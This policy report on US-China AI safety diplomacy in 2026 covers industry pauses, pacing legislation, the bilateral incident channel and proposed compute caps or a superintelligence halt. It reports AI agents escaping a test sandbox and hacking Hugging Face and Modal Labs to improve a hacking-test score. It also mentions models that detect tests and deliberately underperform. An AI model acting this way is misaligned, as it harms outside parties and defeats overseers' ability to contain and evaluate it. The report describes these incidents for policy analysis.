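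The delay is evidence that a leading company can give up time for safety without a law forcing it to. Armstrong's model also predicts this from a company with a comfortable lead. Dearnaley suspected that American companies had become less worried about China because they had made distillation harder and Chinese models had started to fall behind. He offered no proof, but Ahmed's warning in November that China's lag could grow to nine months fits his account.

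Anthropic's delay of one training run may achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use them in the eventual model.

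A short postponement may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it well. Better protection for the weights would make it harder for China or anyone else to steal the model, and Lifland's estimate does not measure that benefit. But outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just moved its chips to a later stage of training, as it might have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

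According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Since then it has run its frontier training without a live internet connection. In August it had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

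Both companies paused for less time than their usual lead over rivals, so neither had to choose between safety and staying ahead. No leading company has yet faced a harder test, such as a safety problem that would take a year to fix while its competitors were three months behind.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described a report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

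### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

Company leaders say they need the government to slow everyone down together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace its development, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but there were still no new laws by the end of November.

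Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined legislation for frontier AI companies. It would include:

- a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations that they license
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees
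- a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to build future models
- government power to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Lifland estimated that if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay AI that can automate AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Anthropic has also agreed to try a 14-day wait. If it kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the first milestone would arrive about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. Even a 14-day wait would do more than the delay to pretraining, because it would apply repeatedly to the research itself.

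Amodei opposes a complete pause. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to the worry that rules would hand victory to China by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

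David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to shut out competitors. He said large companies could absorb the fixed costs, particularly if they sold a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models could not.

Sacks identifies a real danger, since an audit that costs a few million dollars is trivial to Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. How serious the danger is depends on which models the law covers, and Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train. Small models can also be harmful, though. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about systems that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A law that exempted every small model would answer Sacks's objection but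 leave some of those dangers unaddressed.

In September, Sacks responded to Amodei's first call for a slowdown with "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). He thought the companies should stop pretending that they needed permission. He was right that any of them could slow down alone, as Anthropic has since done to a small extent. But a company that does so may let a less careful one take the lead. The companies could agree to slow down together, but competitors who jointly limit their output risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei argues that only a law can guarantee that everyone complies.

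### China as an argument against rules

President Trump has tied any regulation to the rivalry with China. On September 13, the day after Amodei's first appeal, he said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted "to keep it that way". Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about the technology. He also suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. The same day, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and warned about China.

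By November Trump had softened his tone. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards. His condition allows rules that barely slow development, such as requiring companies to report incidents. It would be much harder to reconcile with a rule that held back every American company for a year.

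This position rests on the belief that technological superiority keeps a country safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which examines the argument critically, traces this belief to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski. He held that peace is most likely when one side is clearly stronger, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. If AI determines which country is stronger, slowing its development to check its safety could leave a country exposed.

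A lead over China could help the United States deter a Chinese cyberattack, but it would not protect against an American model that its own developers cannot control. *Against racing to AGI* also disputes that the contest is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It argues that racing adds to several kinds of risk and makes the other side more likely to race, so a country can be better off holding back even if it considers only its own interests.

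American politicians might have resisted AI regulation even without competition from China. Johnson argued that companies are responsible for making their products safe, and many Republicans prefer light regulation in any industry. It is therefore unclear how much the rivalry has limited American AI laws. But Trump and Johnson both brought up China when reporters asked them about slowing down, which suggests that the rivalry at least makes new rules harder to pass.

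### China's own rules

Trump was wrong when he told CBS that China had no such restrictions. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to AI services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, separate rules have required companies to label AI-generated content. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for the state to monitor and assess AI risks.

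China's AI rules are good evidence that a country can regulate AI during a technological contest, since Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones while following those rules. They also weaken the argument that regulation would necessarily leave the United States far behind, because its main rival already regulates AI.

But the Chinese rules have different aims from Amodei's. They require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban material that could undermine the state, so a model could pass a Chinese assessment on political speech and still help someone attack a power station. The 2023 measures also do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, though loss of control could begin with such a model.

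China has also relaxed rules to help its industry. A draft of the 2023 measures would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version only requires them to take effective steps to improve the data. Beijing had many reasons to want its AI companies to grow, so rivalry with the United States may explain only part of the change. Still, Chinese officials face a trade-off similar to the one Washington faces.

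### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also push companies to be more careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which attracts recruits and sometimes customers, and other companies copy it to keep up. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

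This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead other employers about its importance. His more serious objection is that Anthropic has most influence when it is in front, so to lead on safety it must also race towards superintelligence, and it pulls others along in both. If even its best practices are inadequate for superintelligence, as he believes, its influence on safety doesn't justify the racing. Amodei admits that there is a tension, because being ahead also accelerates the field.

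Customers give every developer a simpler reason to be careful. A bank will stop paying for an AI agent that loses its records, and a hospital will not want one that invents test results. A company that makes its AI more reliable can therefore improve safety and increase sales. This contradicts the assumption in Armstrong's model that precautions only slow a team down.

However, customers mainly reward safety they can see. They will notice a model that makes mistakes every day, but not one that behaves well in ordinary use and would resist correction in rare circumstances. They also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, such as a biological attack. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to reduce everyday errors but do little about the catastrophic risks that a US-China plan would cover.

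### Companies or countries?

An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. Amodei wrote that leading US companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, but only a few months apart from each other. In Armstrong's model, how safely the leader works depends on its lead over the second-place team. By that logic, OpenAI and Google put more pressure on Anthropic than any Chinese company does.

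A rival that is far behind can reduce the leader's safety more than a close one if it has more enmity, meaning that it would mind losing more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American competitor trails the leader by 0.1 and has an enmity of 0.25, while a Chinese competitor trails by 0.3 and has an enmity of 1. The American rival alone would limit the leader's safety to 0.4, and the Chinese rival alone would limit it to 0.3. Hostility between the two governments could therefore matter even when Chinese companies are well behind.

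Rivalry among American companies and rivalry with China also need different remedies. Congress could make every American company take the same precautions, so that none would fall behind another by being careful, but it has no such power over Chinese companies. If the United States insists on staying ahead, its lead over China therefore limits how far it can slow down on its own. The waiting period that Amodei proposes might just fit within that lead. Lifland estimates the delay at up to five months and China's lag at roughly four to eight months in mid-2026, and export controls might extend the lead.

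Lifland doubts that a few months would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are not close to knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He concludes that the United States probably can't gain that much time without China's agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that such an agreement could sometimes sustain itself if the leader shared other technical discoveries and the laggard, in return, stayed out of the dangerous part of the race.

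## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI risk so far?

By early December 2026, both governments had committed on record to keeping any decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, holding official talks on AI, and having a way to alert each other to AI incidents. They have not agreed to test, limit or delay any model, and they have published no rules for the alerts.

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Position in early December 2026 |
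| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Included | Included | A political promise with no checks |
| A government dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Included | Included | One exchange in New York, with no public record of another |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents (September 2026) | Included | Included | No announcement that it is working |
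| Humans involved in major military actions (November 2026) | Described by the treasury secretary on television | Absent | No published text |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI (November 2026) | Mentioned by Trump in an interview | Absent | No definition |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Diplomats and national security officials from both countries held the first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Biden White House said the American side raised China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry said its side protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

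Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting, so either can hold the other to it. But the commitment covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still analyse radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a response, and an officer who believed a false warning could then start a nuclear war without breaking the promise.

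### From Beijing to New York

The Trump administration returned to the issue in May 2026, when the president visited Beijing. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agreement seems to have been informal. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it.

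Officials took four months to meet, and the dispute over AI worsened in the meantime. On September 8 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six. China called the accusation groundless.

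Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. China's commerce ministry described part of the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but didn't explain how it would work.

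George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that he considered the meeting a success because both sides had committed to further talks. He expected real results only once the two sides trusted each other more.

### Two texts from one summit

After Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. According to the American fact sheet, quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange by November and set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two agreements, but called the technology "artificial intelligence" and said the next "round" would be in November.

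According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China has not adopted the term. Its foreign ministry calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and in its account of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump uses "super intelligence" while Xi refers to AI.

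Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The two names therefore probably refer to the same technology, and the mismatch does little harm while the governments are only talking. It could matter once they write rules, because AI researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense. Without a shared definition, a government that wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could claim it had nothing to report because the model involved was nowhere near superintelligent.

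The summit also produced a military agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An accident with a military AI system could plausibly be handled through either the AI safety channel or the military one, and neither government has said which it would use.

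### What is public about the incident channel

The channel would let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its AI models. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on three basic points:

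- who would staff the channel
- how serious an incident must be before a government reports it
- what either side must do after an alert

American descriptions of the channel's scope have also varied. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. The fact sheet covers "SI incidents" in general. In November, Bessent described serious incidents involving a country's own models. Suppose a criminal gang in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals. That would threaten American national security, but China might not regard it as an incident involving "its" model, because anyone can download the weights, and might not even know about the attack.

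Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, makes the best case for the channel. He told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism designed for AI crises, and that the two countries would not have to trust each other first, only recognise that they share some weaknesses. He thinks it needs designated contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures, so that each side can find out what happened and what the other intended.

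Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani thinks the two governments could easily set up an AI channel but doubts whether they will use it well.

### How an accident could go wrong

An American company might test an unreleased model by having it try to break into a simulated power company. If the test computers were left connected to the internet, the model could break into a real power company in Guangdong, China, instead.

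Similar accidents have already happened. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A month earlier, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This could happen if engineers in Guangdong saw an intruder coming from an American data centre and moving towards a substation's controls, and had no way of knowing that it was a test gone wrong.

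The American company notices after three hours and has to decide whether to tell the US government, which then has to decide whether to tell China. Because Guangdong still has power, the company's lawyers might call the incident a near miss and wait until Monday. They could defend that choice because the two governments have not agreed on a threshold for reporting. The governments have also given companies no role in the channel, even though a company would usually be the first to know.

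Trade officials negotiated the channel. If they also run it, an alert from Washington would have to pass from them to the people who defend China's power grid and to the commanders deciding how to respond, which could take hours on a weekend.

Once the alert arrives, China will want to know whether the model is still running, what it has copied and how to remove it. The company's records would contain the answers, but sharing them would also reveal how an unreleased American model finds weaknesses in software. The two countries have not agreed that the United States must share the records or shut the model down, or that China must delay retaliation while it checks. Chinese officials might also suspect that an American spy agency had planned the break-in and was using the channel to pass it off as an accident.

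A few simple rules would make that night much less dangerous. They could make any unauthorised entry into another country's infrastructure reportable, even if it caused no damage, and require companies to tell their own government within an hour. Duty officers could staff the channel at all times, and the country responsible could be required to confirm that it had stopped the model and list the computers the model had used. China could then check whether the intrusion stopped when Washington said it would. This would not prove that the break-in was an accident, but it would give Chinese commanders a reason to wait.

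The United States could provide that information without revealing how its model works. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has suggested starting cooperation with limited technical exchanges of this kind, though he warned that distrust could hold back even those.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit the same day that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that he acknowledged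 AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

These positions leave some room for a deal, because an incident channel would give Xi the bilateral coordination he asked for without the global rules Trump objected to. The two leaders are much further apart on wider governance. In July Xi had called for shared international rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, where China also launched its own AI organisation, WAICO.

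The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, because it would also cover conventional war.

The scope of the reported agreement is unclear, because Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would apply to a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles and to a single drone choosing a target, while the second might allow both. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no such agreement, only Xi's general call for human control, whereas both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024. Until China confirms the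 new one, it is safer to treat it as an American description of what the leaders discussed.

The evidence for an agreement on guardrails is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relied on an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions such guardrails. The two presidents may well share this view, but they have not committed their governments to anything specific.

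### Did the November round take place?

There is no public evidence that a separate round of the US-China AI Dialogue took place in November. Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. China's public summary of the dialogue had listed neither subject. A week after Bessent's remarks, with the summit about to start, neither government had announced a date for the talks.

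Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a round of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, the round may have been delayed, or the governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised meeting. In its fact sheet, the US had promised only an "exchange" by November, and Prokerala had guessed in September that this meant the Shenzhen summit. China's promise of a "round" sounds more like a meeting of officials. Neither government has since published a testing standard, a reporting threshold or a list of contacts.

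As of December 5, the next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on December 14 and 15, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "supporting super intelligence" among the summit's themes, but in the context of innovation. Trade will also limit the time the presidents have for AI. According to AsiaOne, they still have to complete a round of tariff cuts and decide what happens to the trade truce, which expires on January 10.

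### American fears and Chinese suspicions

Washington worries mainly that cooperation would help a rival. After agreeing to the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

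This concern is strongest about testing. If American officials showed their Chinese counterparts how they measure a model's hacking ability, Chinese developers could use the method to make their models safer, but also to make them better at hacking. The US government already publishes some of its test results, including those for DeepSeek and GLM, so it evidently thinks it can share part of this work safely. Telling China whom to call in an emergency would be even less risky.

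Beijing suspects that safety talks would preserve the American lead. It says it takes AI safety seriously, but it has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Chen told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

China has good reasons for this suspicion, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants China to slow down while the United States speeds ahead. If both countries stopped training more powerful models tomorrow, the United States would stay ahead and keep far more computing power, so it could move faster when the pause ended. Some leading American advocates of a slowdown also want to keep China behind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, but as Lim and Kok noted, he also warned in it that the United States and other countries would be in serious danger if China pulled ahead.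 And the US government tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

These fears help explain why the two governments have not agreed to limit their models, but they are a poor explanation for the gaps in the incident channel. A phone number and a reporting threshold would not slow either country's research or reveal much about it. The gaps are more likely due to a lack of time, the difficulty of defining an incident and the choice of officials to run the talks.

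### Why trade officials are running the talks

Bessent and He Lifeng are mainly trade negotiators, and China's commerce ministry placed the first exchange under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials handled the 2024 talks in Geneva.

The arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and already meet regularly. They also set up the Board of Trade, which deals with tariff cuts and held its first meeting by video on November 13. Chen, who spoke to Ng in Shenzhen, thought that progress on easier subjects such as farm goods could build trust for harder ones such as AI and chips.

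But it also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs, chips and rare earths. A negotiator could withhold cooperation on incidents to win a concession on chips, or a dispute over soybeans could delay the next meeting. If the trade truce collapses in January, the AI talks could end too, just when the two governments would have a greater need to prevent misunderstandings. Trade officials are also unlikely to know how to tell a malfunctioning model from a deliberate attack. They would need help from technical and military experts, and neither government has named any.

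Some analysts are more hopeful. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press after the Washington summit that the two sides seemed to want stability that depended less on Trump and Xi's personal relationship. He pointed to the planned working-level contacts, military talks and crisis mechanisms. Those contacts have produced few public results on AI so far.

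### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The United States and China also meet in wider forums. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two of them in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities each year. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies and others discuss that evidence and share what has worked. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI.

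China has long wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and in February 2026 the United States and one other country voted against the panel's membership, while 117 voted in favour. The panel could still help the two governments, for example by proposing a scale for classifying AI incidents. They could then adopt it for their own channel without either having to accept the other's wording.

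Britain has proposed a more ambitious agreement. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

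Xi's language about human control is close to Burnham's, so China may find that general principle easy to accept. Independent checks on Chinese companies would be much harder for it to accept. Trump's opposition to global regulation is a more immediate obstacle, though he might accept a voluntary agreement that left enforcement to each country. The G20 has the advantage of including both powers and most other large economies. Disclosure of incidents is probably the most promising part of the compact, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed with each other on the principle of disclosure.

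## What could a joint safety plan contain, and could it be checked?

A joint safety plan could be as modest as a shared definition of an AI incident or as ambitious as a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence. Washington and Beijing could start on the modest proposals now because these need little trust or checking. Limits on training are harder because neither country can yet verify what the other's data centres are computing, though each could probably spot a very large secret data centre in the other.

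| Proposal | What each side would reveal or give up | Could the other side check it today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared definitions and incident reports | Basic facts about accidents | It needs little checking |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some knowledge of how to test models | It needs little checking |
| Joint action against misuse | Information about threats, and some freedom to release dangerous models | Partly |
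| Red lines | Freedom to build certain kinds of AI | Mostly not |
| Limits on the largest training runs | The location and use of its chips | Only in part |
| A halt to superintelligence | All of the above, and some research | No |

### Definitions and incident reports

The incident channel agreed in September still has no public rules. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the governments could write them gradually. At an October event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggested they start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure requirements for later.

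*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common definition of an AI incident and standards for how serious an incident must be before a country reports it, what the country should share, and with whom. Such standards give away few secrets because they record what both sides already know. Governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies, but Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception and note that the most influential standards bodies still work.

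Chinese officials might also suspect, with some reason, that the talks are a way to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, argued that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" and helps it understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Starting with incidents that are already public would limit what either side could learn this way.

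### Sharing ways to test models

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the Brookings audience that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either country. He suggested discussing how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, how to test models that behave differently when they realise they are being tested, and how to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that models can't escape. The last problem is urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a locked test environment and also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. They were trying to get a better score on a hacking test.

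Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers of working with a rival on safety. The work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They judged that rivals could most safely share research on verification and on protocols, such as incident standards, and that sharing computing infrastructure and methods for testing models was riskier.

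Testing methods are sensitive because testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model, and sharing those methods could make the other country's models more dangerous. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. To reduce this risk, the two countries could share the software that runs tests and keep the most dangerous test questions to themselves.

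There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons, and an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

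### Acting together against misuse

In September, Xi called for the two countries to jointly prevent the misuse of AI. They already have agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests the Financial Action Task Force, the global body against money laundering, as a possible model for AI. Each government would make its cloud companies check who their customers are, and the governments would align their rules without a treaty. A criminal group that an American company turned away would then find it harder to rent the same chips from a Chinese one.

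Customer checks do nothing about open-weight models. A stronger rule would require tests before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing how much a frontier model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and delaying wide deployment until the developer has dealt with any unacceptable risk.

This rule would hurt China more than the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Beijing might see it as an attack on its most successful way of competing. The best reply is that a model able to help terrorists build a biological weapon would threaten China too, and that the rule would not affect most open-weight models.

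### Red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. An AI should not:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval
- unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
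- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things

Companies have since moved closer to some of these lines. Z.ai's plan for a "fully self-training" model would not cross the first line if people approved each improvement, but their approval would mean little if they could not understand the work. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on their own, and whether they crossed the fourth line depends on what counts as serious harm.

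James Andrew Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he preferred standards and guidelines.

Red lines are also hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares them with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow had two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. But they carried different warheads, and trained inspectors could measure that physical difference. No measurement yet reveals in advance whether an AI model will do something harmful.

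Baker and colleagues' partial answer is that, whatever the rule, most of the work lies in establishing which model, data and code a developer used, so that somebody can test them. But a test can miss a dangerous ability, especially if the model detects the test and performs below its ability, so proof that a model passed doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

### Limits on the largest training runs

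On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown; Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, said they wanted tools to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

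The blog amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification tools would let both countries slow down without "having to naively trust one another".

The most common proposal is to cap the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which specify a cap. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. DeepSeek used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, so the strictest cap would forbid a run of that size, while the loosest would allow one 250 times as large.

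Both countries would have to disclose where their chips are and what the chips are being used for. The United States would also give up part of its lead, because China could catch up while American companies waited at the cap. China would be suspicious of the cap, as it would be of any pause, because the United States would keep its advantage in chips. Raising the cap in agreed steps would ease both worries a little, because neither side would be accepting its current position permanently.

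A fixed cap also weakens with time. By one estimate, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers would need 1/81 as much after four years, so a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²³ to block the same abilities. Many more people could afford enough computing to break that lower cap.

### A halt to superintelligence

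In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would put such a ban into practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under their draft:

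- The United States and China would be the first members of a council that governs the agreement, and could add others.
- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- Countries would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
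- Members would use export controls and sanctions against violators, including countries outside the agreement, and could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

People could keep using today's AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt might last decades. Scher and his co-authors want so many countries to join because they think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they think somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

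The research ban is the most controversial part, since it would restrict what scientists may study and require governments to monitor them. Critics worry that this would strengthen authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues accept the danger but think the current path is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. This argument will convince people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant or impossible will see heavy surveillance with little benefit.

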